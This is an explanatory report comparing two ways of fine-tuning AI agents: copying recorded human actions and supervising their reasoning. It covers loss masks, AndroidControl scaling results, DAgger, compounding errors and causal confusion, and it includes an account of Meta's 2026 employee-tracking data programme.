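# Training AI agents to copy human actions compared with supervising the reasoning behind them

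## What is an action trace, and what does it mean to supervise the process?

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, choosing an action after each observation. Most current agents run on large language models, often ones that can also read images. They use software much as people do, by clicking and typing in a browser, tapping on a phone screen, editing files or calling tools directly. To make an agent better at such work, developers usually fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples of the tasks it will face.

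A developer can record what people did, click by click, and train the model to do the same. Alternatively, the developer can train the model using the reasoning that led to each action, or judgements of whether the action was good. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who present a training method for phone agents in *MobileRL*, note that recordings of people at work often contain only the actions. The reasoning and judgements then have to come from another source, which takes extra resources. Researchers disagree about how much benefit they add, especially on tasks unlike those in the training data.

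### The agent loop

An agent receives an instruction, such as "file my expenses for the Lisbon trip", and then an observation, which may be a screenshot, the text of a web page or the output of a tool. It picks an action, the software carries it out, and the agent receives a new observation. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps. The list of possible actions can be short. Xu and colleagues' phone agent, for example, can tap, swipe, type, press and hold, launch an app, go home, go back, wait and finish.

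*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines the history before step *t* as the sequence of observations and actions so far, ending with the current screenshot. In this report, the history *h* also includes the instruction and anything the agent wrote earlier. The next action is *a*. The reasoning trace, *r*, is the text that a model or person writes before an action to work out what to do. The policy is the rule that turns *h* into *r* and *a*. Here it is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: instruction, observations, actions and any written reasoning. An action trace is a trajectory that holds observations and actions but no reasoning.

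In practice *h* is shorter than the full record, because screenshots and web pages take up a lot of space. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives its web agent all its earlier thoughts and actions but only the latest screenshot. The research agent in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) keeps only its five most recent tool results. Written reasoning can therefore also serve as memory. An agent that wrote down the total on a receipt twenty steps ago still has the figure after the screenshot is dropped.

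### One step in an expense claim

Filing an expense claim is a realistic test of such agents, and the benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) includes it among 108 long computer tasks. The agent has to follow a tutorial, use an old reimbursement portal, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and respond to a new message that arrives midway.

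In one invented step from a simpler claim, the form requires proof of payment for a hotel. The agent has already opened two files, a booking confirmation for €412 and an invoice for €389 marked "paid". Both appear in the upload window, with the confirmation above the invoice. The person who made the recording clicked the invoice, at screen position (640, 388).

The action trace holds the screenshot and `click(640, 388)`. A reasoning trace for the same step might read: "The form requires proof of payment. The booking confirmation only gives a quoted price, and the invoice is marked paid, so I will attach the invoice." Without that text, the click fits several rules equally well: attach the paid document, attach the one with the smaller amount, or attach whatever is in the lower row. More recordings, with the files in a different order or with different prices, could rule out some of these.

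### Fine-tuning and the loss mask

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or symbols. A command such as `click(640, 388)` is a short sequence of tokens like any other. Supervised fine-tuning takes a recorded sequence and adjusts the network to make each recorded token more probable, given the tokens before it. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If we treat the whole click as one token and the model assigns it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. Because probabilities sum to one, making the recorded click more probable reduces the total probability of the other possible actions, including any that would have worked just as well.

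Developers rarely train on every token. The loss mask is the choice of which tokens in a trajectory the model is trained to reproduce. With *m* equal to 1 for a chosen token and 0 for any other, the loss for one trajectory is

$$L = -\frac{\sum_j m_j \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_j m_j}$$

where the *x* are the tokens in order. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents on physics problems, uses a loss of this form. Its mask is 1 for the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answers, and 0 for the instructions and for whatever the tools return. The masked tokens stay visible to the model, which reads them and makes use of them but gets no training in predicting them.

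*ACC* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard practice for agents, with the drawback that a tool's output affects training only through the tokens that come after it, and mostly through the next action. If a fact on a receipt matters only at the final review, the training signal connecting the fact to the review is weak.

Other masks train the model on different parts of the same file. According to *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), behaviour cloning, the older name for training a policy to imitate recorded behaviour, generally covers only action tokens. *TimeWarp* extends it to the agent's thinking, planning and memory notes. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) keeps the data and the model fixed but includes the observations in the loss, so the network also learns to predict what the screen will show after the click. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that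 must decide whether to intervene, tries a mask that keeps the reasoning in the model's context but trains only the final decision. A dataset can therefore contain reasoning that the model never learned to write, so one has to check the mask.

### The same step as four training records

The invoice click can enter training in four ways.

| Kind of supervision | What goes in | What the training signal is |
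|---|---|---|
| Action copying | The history *h* | The recorded action, `click(640, 388)` |
| Reasoning copying | The history *h* | The reasoning about proof of payment, then `click(640, 388)` |
| Step scoring | The history *h* and a candidate action, such as a click on the booking confirmation | A score for that action, here 0 |
| Outcome supervision | The whole attempt, up to the submitted claim | Pass or fail |

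One agent may go through several of these in turn. Xu and colleagues first train an agent on human demonstrations without reasoning, then on demonstrations to which a model has added reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks itself and receives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt.

Scoring each step requires a judge, often a process reward model. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that these models assess partial work, while outcome reward models assess only the final answer. In He and colleagues' system, the judge receives the instruction, the earlier actions and the proposed action, with the target marked on the screenshot, and returns 0 or 1. The agent never carries out these candidate clicks, so the judge has to score them without seeing their results. Because the candidates can include actions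 that nobody recorded, the training signal can mark an action as wrong, which copying successful recordings cannot do.

Outcome supervision has to use a single reward to judge every step of a long attempt. A common method, which Xu and colleagues build on, runs the agent several times on the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the claim pass, every step in the passing attempts gets a weight of about +1.73 and every step in the failing ones about −0.58. An attempt that attached the right invoice and then mistyped the bank account number fails, so the method penalises the invoice click along with the typing error. Conversely, Hao and colleagues note that a successful attempt can contain redundant actions, which get the same credit as the useful ones.

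A more detailed measure of the outcome helps a little. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. In June 2026, the best-scoring agent completed only 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the partial credit, so a pass-or-fail score would have left out much of the progress it made. The checkpoints still measure only the outcome, because they check the final state regardless of how the agent reached it.

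### What is supervised, and by what means

People arguing about "process" and "outcome" often confuse what is supervised (actions, reasoning or results) with how it is supervised (by copying an example or scoring an attempt). Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an experiment at DeepMind on school mathematics. They class training on written solutions as process-based and training on the final answer alone as outcome-based, although both are copying. They also trained two models to give a numerical score after each line of a solution. One learned from human labels that marked whether the steps so far were correct, and the other from labels that marked only whether the final answer was right. The second model therefore scored every step even though its training labels were based only on results.

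Unlike solving mathematics problems, using a computer involves actions such as clicks, so developers can supervise an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Popular methods combine the categories of supervision. He and colleagues call filtered behaviour cloning the most prevalent way to train computer-use agents. The developer collects many attempts, discards those that failed, and trains the model to copy the thoughts and actions in the rest. The results determine which attempts enter the data, but the model still learns by copying. In other methods, the agent proposes several actions, and a rule rewards those that match the recorded one in type, target and text. These methods score actions, but they score them by how well they imitate the recording, so a valid alternative to the recorded click earns nothing. Readers therefore learn little from a phrase like "trained with process supervision"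 unless they also know which signal was used at which stage.

The research organisation Ought uses "process" more broadly. It calls a system outcome-based if developers optimise it for how well it works empirically, and process-based if they judge each part by whether it is structurally the right thing to do. One of its examples is an adviser for business decisions. Training the adviser to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance counts as process-based, because the training does not depend on how the decisions turned out. By the same test, copying an accountant's clicks supervises the process even if the recording contains no reasoning. Discarding the failed attempts would make the method more outcome-based.

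Both uses are coherent, but the wider one covers both action copying and reasoning copying, and most of the experiments measure the difference between them. From here on, this report uses "process supervision" in the narrower sense, to mean a training signal on the intermediate steps of a task, given through reasoning copying or step scoring. A click is also an intermediate step, but by convention this report treats action copying separately, because a recorded click includes neither the reason for the choice nor an assessment of it.

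### What counts as an unfamiliar task

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) define generalisation in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* as consistently high performance across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, an agent fine-tuned on one airline's website should also be able to book flights on another's. They complain that researchers use the word for very different abilities, such as handling objects in various indoor scenes and using websites for travel and shopping. It therefore helps to specify what is new in the test.

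A new task in the same environment is the mildest change, though some new tasks are a bigger change than others. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) cites a phone benchmark that separates new instances of a known task from new task templates. For the expense agent, a claim with different dates and amounts would be a new instance, while withdrawing a submitted claim would be a new template.

A new interface version changes the screens but keeps the same task and data. Ishmam and Marino built six versions of each of three websites, modelled on different eras of web design. They found that agents working from page text became brittle after being fine-tuned on a single version.

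*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents achieve the same goals when the app changes. It ran each of 100 task templates on its original Android app and on other apps with the same function, using the same test of success. Eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones.

A new environment may change which actions exist and what they do. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trains agents in one text-based environment at a time and tests them in the others.

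All four are ways of being out of distribution, or unlike the training data in a stated respect. Overfitting means that gains on the training tasks do not appear outside them, or turn into losses there. Detecting it requires scores from before and after training, because a lower score outside the training data may only mean that, for example, the new app is harder to use. Suppose fine-tuning raises the expense agent's score from 20% to 50% on the portal it trained on and from 15% to 30% on another company's portal. The agent still does much worse on the second portal, but half of the gain has carried over. If its score there had fallen from 15% to 10%, the agent would have overfitted.

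The 11-point drop that Tran and colleagues measured is the less conclusive kind of evidence, because they tested finished agents, and generally only the developers know which apps those agents were trained on. Still, one agent's results suggest that it overfitted to an established benchmark's tasks. UI Voyager-4B, a small model trained to operate screens, succeeded on 53.9% of the benchmark's templates but on 23.2% of newly written templates in the same apps. The new templates were no harder in general, since the 13 agents averaged 46.0% on the old ones and 45.2% on the new. Only the model's scores from before it was trained to operate screens could confirm that it overfitted.

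## How is an agent trained to copy human actions?

Action copying needs recordings of people doing tasks, and most of the work lies in making these recordings and cleaning them up.

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) helped to establish the method for language models. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave people a text-only web browser and asked them to research answers to questions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 of these demonstrations, which taught it to use the same commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. They then trained a second model on people's preferences between answers and used it to pick the best of many attempts.

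In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues wanted to use online videos of people playing Minecraft, but the videos did not show which keys the players pressed. They paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged the keys, and trained a model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting an action from earlier frames only, because the later frames show its result, such as the player jumping. The model labelled about 70,000 hours of video, and a policy then learned to copy the inferred actions using only past frames.

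Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) documented the whole procedure for phones in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*. Their dataset, AndroidControl, holds 15,283 demonstrations of 14,548 different tasks in 833 Android apps. They fine-tuned PaLM 2S, a Google model that is now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but a developer starting today would still face the same choices.

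### Choosing tasks and recording people

Li and colleagues trained 20 annotators for several weeks each, then paid them to work over the course of a year. A language model wrote generic descriptions of what apps in 40 categories can do, such as creating a note with details. The annotators turned these into specific tasks in apps they chose, so the tasks covered less popular and regional apps as well as Gmail and Amazon. For the last four months, the annotators also played 20 invented people, each with a job, hobbies and weekend plans, to make the tasks more varied.

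Each demonstration began with a written goal, for example "Add an alarm to wake me up on Saturday mornings at 6am". The annotator then operated a real phone through a web page on a desktop computer. The page offered eight actions: click, long press, enter text, scroll, go home, go back, open an app and wait. After every action, the page showed a new screenshot and recorded it along with the structured list of on-screen elements that Android keeps for accessibility tools.

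Before each action, the annotator also typed a short description of it, such as "set the hours to 6". Action traces don't normally include such descriptions, though the annotators rarely gave a reason for the action. Li and colleagues used the descriptions only as input and didn't train their model to write them, so the training still counts as action copying.

### From a recording to training examples

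A general-purpose recorder captures low-level events such as pointer movements, button presses and releases, and key presses. The developer has to convert these into a small, fixed set of agent actions. AndroidControl avoided much of this work because annotators picked their actions from a menu, but some conversion remained. Each tap was recorded only as a position on the screen, so Li and colleagues found the smallest screen element containing that position and used the element's centre as the model's target answer. They also merged each text entry with the click before it, which places the cursor in the field, into a single "type" action.

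The next job is to remove bad examples. Li and colleagues instructed annotators to avoid unnecessary actions and to tag each attempt as successful, failed, or infeasible if the app did not support the task. They also discarded individual taps that landed on an empty area or on something missing from the accessibility list, but kept those taps in the history of later steps, which may depend on them. The drawback of such filtering is that a recording without detours contains few examples of a person noticing a mistake and fixing it.

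The developer also has to decide how much information to give the model. Screens in the training set had an average of 222 elements, so Li and colleagues kept only switches, text fields and elements with text, which usually left fewer than 50. The model received the goal, a description of the current screen and a written list of earlier actions, such as `click [Search]` followed by "successful". It received no screenshots or descriptions of earlier screens. They note that earlier actions nearly always succeed in recordings, but some will fail on a live phone.

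A recording ends when the person finishes, so a model trained on unedited recordings has no example of deciding to stop. Li and colleagues therefore added a "terminate" action to the end of every demonstration, with the value "successful" or "infeasible". Keeping the infeasible attempts gave the agent examples of giving up on an impossible task.

This processing changes the data considerably. The training portion of AndroidControl began with 74,722 recorded actions in 13,604 demonstrations. Adding one stopping step to each demonstration would have brought the total to 88,326, but the final count was 70,796, so merging and discarding must have removed about 17,500 steps. Nearly a fifth of the remaining examples teach the model when to stop.

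### The loss for a single tap

Training uses the masked loss from the previous section, with the mask set to 1 on the tokens of the recorded actions and to 0 on everything else. If $a_{t,k}$ is token number *k* of the action at step *t*, $h_t$ is the history at that step, π is the policy and *N* is the total number of action tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{k}\log \pi(a_{t,k} \mid h_t,\, a_{t,<k})$$

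The term $a_{t,<k}$ means that the model predicts each token given the recorded tokens before it. During training, the model always continues from what the person did, even where it would have done something else.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the goal is "search for lord of the rings" and the correct action is a click at (539, 2078), the centre of a search bar near the bottom of the screen. Suppose the action consists of three tokens, `click`, `539` and `2078`, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms, 0.105, 0.693 and 0.916, which is 0.57. The probability of the whole action is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18%. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.17 and the probability of the whole action rises to 61%.

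The loss gives no credit for a click at (540, 2080), which would open the same search bar. When Li and colleagues tested the finished model, however, they accepted any click inside the right element and treated opening an app by name as equal to tapping its icon. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, it also gives longer actions more weight. A long typed message counts for more than a tap on "Send", even if the tap is the step that matters.

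### What more demonstrations bought

Li and colleagues measured step accuracy, the share of recorded steps at which the model chose the same action as the annotator or an equivalent one. Before fine-tuning, PaLM 2S scored 19.5% on familiar kinds of task. The best score from any model without fine-tuning was 42.1%, from GPT-4 Turbo when it was prompted for reasoning. After fine-tuning on all the training demonstrations, PaLM 2S, though a smaller model, scored 71.5% on the same sample of steps.

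They built the dataset mainly to find out how accuracy grows with the number of demonstrations. One test set held 721 demonstrations drawn randomly from the same pool as the training data. Three others held tasks, apps or whole categories of app absent from training. These three sets overlapped somewhat and held between 631 and 803 demonstrations each. At every training set size, they tested the model with and without the annotator's description of the step. In the table below, "unfamiliar" is the average across the three overlapping test sets.

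| Training demonstrations | Goal only, familiar | Goal only, unfamiliar | Step described, familiar | Step described, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.3% | 58.6% | 62.1% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.0% | 72.3% | 70.5% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.8% | 81.9% | 75.8% |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 83.2% | 77.5% |

Copying human actions helped on unfamiliar tasks. As the number of demonstrations increased from 1,000 to 13,604, the accuracy of an agent given only the goal rose by 13.2 points on familiar tasks and 7.5 points on unfamiliar ones, so more than half of the gain carried over. But the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks kept widening, from 1 point with 100 demonstrations to 12 points with the full set.

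The gap is less than half as large when the model also gets a description of the step. If the description is "set the hours to 6", the model only has to find the right control, and that skill seems to transfer fairly well between apps. When it gets only the goal, it must also decide what to do next. The comparison is rough, since a described step is easier in every respect, but it suggests that much of the difficulty with unfamiliar apps is in deciding what to do, and an action trace doesn't explain those decisions.

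Each tenfold increase in the number of demonstrations raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points. Li and colleagues extrapolated from this trend to estimate how much data an agent would need to become reliable. If errors at different steps are independent and the agent never recovers from one, finishing 95% of five-step tasks requires 99% accuracy at each step, since 0.99 to the fifth power is about 0.95.

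| Target | Demonstrations needed, familiar | Demonstrations needed, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of steps correct, step described | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of steps correct, goal only | 1 million | 60 million |
| 99% of steps correct, goal only | 2 million | 150 million |

At the pace of the original collection, 2 million demonstrations would take about 2,600 annotators working for a year, and 150 million would take nearly 200,000. Li and colleagues concluded that copying alone might be a workable but expensive way to get good performance on familiar tasks, and might not be enough for unfamiliar ones.

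These estimates extrapolate across several orders of magnitude from one model, and they could be too high or too low. The true requirement may be lower because the test marks a valid alternative route as an error, and a live agent can sometimes undo a mistake. It may be higher because the gains shrank on unfamiliar tasks when the agent was given only the goal. Going from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations added 8.7 points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 added 6.8. If every further tenfold increase also added 6.8 points, reaching 95% would take close to three billion demonstrations, compared with the paper's estimate of 60 million. Part of this slowdown may come from a change in method, because the runs with 1,000 or more demonstrations adjusted more of the model's weights than the smaller runs did.

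Base models have also become stronger since 2024, and an agent that starts training already knowing how most apps work may need far fewer recordings. Li and colleagues' curves cannot be used to estimate how many fewer.

### Fine-tuned agents in 2026

In 2024 it made sense to compare a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one, because both looked at a screen and chose where to click. By late 2026 the leading agents do more than click. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba project, describes a shift during the year from clicking towards programming. Systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra combine clicks with shell commands and other tools, and OpenAI now recommends having the model write its clicks as code, in the same program as its other operations.

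Zhou and colleagues measured what this adds by changing the software around eight existing frontier models so that each could write programs and decide when to look at the screen. On tasks from *OSWorld 2.0*, their average partial score was 19.6 points higher than that of agents limited to the graphical interface, and they took 53% fewer steps per task. Some of the gain came from access to a command line. Compared with agents that could already use both clicks and shell commands, agents that wrote programs mixing the two scored 6.1 points higher.

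None of this gain came from further training on human recordings, and recordings of clicks would have been a poor source for it. A person may rename 200 files by clicking through them one at a time, while an agent can write a short loop. An agent that only copies clicks learns the slower method, because its action set was fixed before training and doesn't include writing a loop. A developer could record programmers writing scripts, but those recordings wouldn't show how most people use a computer.

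Fine-tuning on demonstrations is still used as one of several training stages, as in Xu and colleagues' phone agent. Unfamiliar tasks also remain a concern for small specialised models, as the drop in UI Voyager-4B's score on newly written tasks suggests. The role of copying in the strongest systems is less clear. Zhou and colleagues describe GPT-6 Astra as largely closed, with no public weights or trajectories, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its skill at operating a screen comes from copying human actions.

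### Recording ordinary work at Meta

Demonstrations made specifically for training are slow and expensive to produce, so an attractive alternative is to record people doing work they would do anyway. Meta began doing this on a large scale in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*. It started installing software on US employees' work computers to log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, covered a list of approved apps and websites. Meta said that its models needed real examples of how people use computers, such as choosing from dropdown menus, and told staff that they could help by "just doing their daily work".

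Many employees objected and asked how Meta would keep health, financial and user data out of the logs, especially since the approved list included Gmail. Platformer reported in *The week that Meta employees became training data* that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that the project had passed a privacy review and that nobody could opt out on a company laptop. Meta left out its European staff, whom privacy and labour laws protect from such tracking. In the same week, it confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, and some employees feared they were training their replacements.

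The protest included flyers at several US offices and an online petition, and some employees ignored the consent request or disabled the program in their device settings, according to heise online's *After protests*. In June, after more than 1,500 people had signed the petition, Meta gave staff a button that paused the tracking for up to 30 minutes. Staff could also apply for a full exemption, but the memo did not give the criteria, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. Meta also said that only a few engineers had access to the raw data.

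That assurance was wrong. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026) reported that Meta discovered on 18 June that employees across the company could open the collected data, and that its first fix failed. According to a security notice seen by WIRED (*Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*), 45,000 database tables were exposed, and their contents included private conversations and performance data. One employee also reported finding personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta paused the programme on 22 June while it investigated, and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

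The programme was still suspended in mid-September, by which time the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta said that it had not cancelled the programme and that taking part would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any model on it, so the episode illustrates the difficulty of collecting such logs but provides no evidence yet of how well agents learn from them.

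### What a log of ordinary work leaves out

Such logs do have advantages over demonstrations made to order. AndroidControl's annotators acted out invented errands that averaged 5.5 steps. An office log records skilled people doing real work for hours, using shortcuts they have picked up over years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the programme by arguing that models improve through exposure to skilled workers. The log also keeps the mistakes and corrections that Li and colleagues asked their annotators to avoid.

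But a log lacks much of what a training example needs. Suppose an employee files the expense claim from the previous section while answering messages and preparing a presentation. Nobody wrote down the goal, so the developer has to guess it from the activity. The log doesn't mark where the claim begins and ends, and the claim's steps are mixed with those of the other tasks. The claim also isn't labeled as a success or failure, so the developer cannot easily remove failed attempts.

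Another problem is that Meta's tool took screenshots only occasionally. AndroidControl saved one for every action, so each click came with the screen the person was looking at. A click at (640, 388) means little if the last screenshot is a minute old and shows a different window. Baker and colleagues could recover missing key presses in Minecraft because they had continuous video, but reconstructing missing screens from key presses is much harder.

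The log will also lack some of the information that guided the employee. The list of approved apps did not cover everything on the computer, and the log can't capture conversations in person. If a colleague mentions that the booking confirmation does not count as proof of payment, the log shows only that the employee clicked the invoice. A developer collecting data specifically for training could ask annotators to type their reason before each click. With a passive log, someone has to supply the reasons afterwards. The OpenCUA project has a model write them from the recorded screens and actions, but a model working this way would not have access to the colleague's remark.

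## Why do copied actions fail in situations the recordings did not cover?

Copied actions can fail because the person knew something that the recording doesn't contain, as in the example of the colleague's remark about proof of payment. They can also fail because the agent's own mistakes take it to screens that no person recorded, or because the agent learned to respond to a cue that accompanied the person's action without causing it.

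### Small errors add up

The calculation used for five-step phone tasks gives much lower success rates for longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of finishing a 20-step task without error. At 99% per step, the probability is about 82%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is probably false for an agent trained by copying. Its recordings mostly show screens that people reached by acting correctly, so once the expense agent has opened the wrong menu, it is more likely to make a second mistake. Researchers call the cause covariate shift, which means that the agent receives different inputs in use than it did in training.

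Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε*ₜ* be the agent's error rate at step *t* in the situations an expert would be in, and let ε be the average over all steps. Until its first mistake, the agent is in the same situations as the expert, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε*ₜ*. In the worst case the agent is lost from then on, and pays 1 for each of the *T* − *t* + 1 steps that remain. The expected cost beyond the expert's is therefore

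$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

With a 1% error rate at every step, the middle expression gives 2.1 lost steps in a 20-step task and 8.2 in a 40-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of lost steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites constructed examples in which the total error does grow with the square of the task's length. Mistakes in ordinary software are often easier to recover from, since an agent can usually back out of a wrong menu.

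In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far agents that fix software bugs drift from the model they were trained to copy. They took two student models trained on successful trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran the students and Claude repeatedly on ten problems. They then used another model to turn the history at each turn into a list of numbers, so that similar histories got similar numbers. The distance between the students and Claude dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Claude's own runs stayed close to one another throughout. The measure also picks up harmless differences in approach, so it shows that the students reached situations unlike those in Claude's runs, but not how much of the distance came from mistakes.

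### Asking the expert about the agent's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues introduced the standard remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The developer first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then attempts the task, and an expert states what they would have done in each situation it reached, including the ones it reached by mistake. The developer adds these answers to the dataset, retrains on all the data and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a weak policy doesn't spend the whole attempt stuck.

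In one test, a program learned to steer a kart around a track floating in space by copying a human player. With plain copying, extra laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the copying program had no examples of standing right up against one and often got stuck there.

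The benefit depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert then takes over. If the agent's error rate is ε in the situations it actually reaches, the added penalty is at most *u* × *T* × ε, which grows in proportion to the task length *T* if *u* stays fixed. If the penalty is counted in extra steps, attaching the wrong receipt might add two, one to remove it and one to attach the right one. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, that comes to 0.4 extra steps. But if the wrong click submits the claim permanently, *u* can be as large as the rest of the task, and the guarantee is no better than the original one. The proof that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate in the situations it reaches assumes a bowl-shaped training loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

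It still seems to help language-model agents. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small student models to fix software bugs, with a larger model as the teacher. Either the student or the teacher acted at each turn, but the teacher always supplied the answer for training. They tested the trained students on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports.

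| Student model | Before training | Copying the teacher's successful runs | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 11.2% | 22.9% | 27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.7% | 23.4% | 29.8% |

Plain copying produced most of the gain, but with DAgger the smaller model solved about 20 more tasks and the larger one about 30 more. Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's predictions differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself. Under plain copying, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This supports the explanation that DAgger helps by training the student on situations it reaches itself.

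Lauffer and colleagues used a variant that uses fewer resources, in which the student starts the task and the teacher takes over at a random point and finishes it. A student trained on 961 of these mixed runs and 2,000 full teacher runs solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.0% for one trained on 3,000 full teacher runs. The improvement depended on a loss mask that excluded the student's own turns from the training loss. Without the mask, the score was 31.8%, almost the same as before the extra training.

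*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises two objections to using plain DAgger for such agents. Many actions prove right or wrong only later, so a teacher judging one step at a time may correct the wrong thing. The teacher can also be mistaken. These concerns are reasonable, but in Li, Qiang and colleagues' experiment a fallible teacher labelled every turn and the students still improved.

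The amount of work is a bigger obstacle when the expert is a person. A thousand attempts of 20 steps each would need 20,000 human answers per round, many of them about odd situations that take time to understand. A passive log of office work can't supply these answers, because the employee never sees the agent's mistakes.

### When length stops mattering

The *T*² bound takes the error rate as given. In practice, longer recordings also contain more training examples, which should push the error rate down. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that under certain conditions this cancels the effect of length entirely. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result. If a developer trains on *n* expert trajectories and chooses the best policy from a set Π containing |Π| candidates, then with probability at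 least 1 − δ,

$$\text{expert's score} - \text{agent's score} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The formula doesn't include the length of the task. If log(|Π|/δ) were 50 and the developer had 20,000 trajectories, the agent's success rate would be at most 7 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task took 20 steps or 200. Real networks have far too many possible settings for the formula to give a useful number, but it shows that copying doesn't have to get worse as tasks get longer.

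The result needs several assumptions:

- The set of candidates includes the expert's actual policy, so the network could in principle match the expert exactly.
- Training uses the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and finds the best candidate.
- The score for the whole attempt lies between 0 and 1, as with pass or fail. If every step could cost up to 1, the total at stake would itself grow with length.
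- The set of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the task, which is reasonable if the same network chooses every action.
- The agent faces tasks drawn from the same source as the recordings.

Because of the last assumption, the guarantee covers the agent's own mistakes on familiar kinds of task, but not tasks in a new app or on a redesigned website.

The first assumption, that some candidate matches the expert exactly, often fails too. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that errors can then grow with length again, even when one candidate is very close, because training may not find that candidate. They also proved that no training objective that adds up losses step by step can avoid this in the worst case, including those that methods like DAgger use. Their examples of a mismatch include a small model copying a much stronger one and an expert who acts on information that the model never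 sees.

### Learning the wrong cue

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate a different problem with two self-driving programs. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the first performs badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on. In the recordings that rule works nearly all the time, since a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. When the program drives, the light stays off until the program brakes, so it never starts.

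Seeing more of the history can make an agent worse, because it can learn to repeat the previous action instead of responding to the current situation. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times. The rule "repeat the previous action" is 98% accurate, but it is wrong in the 20 frames where braking starts or stops, which are the frames that require a decision. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread among agents that see past observations.

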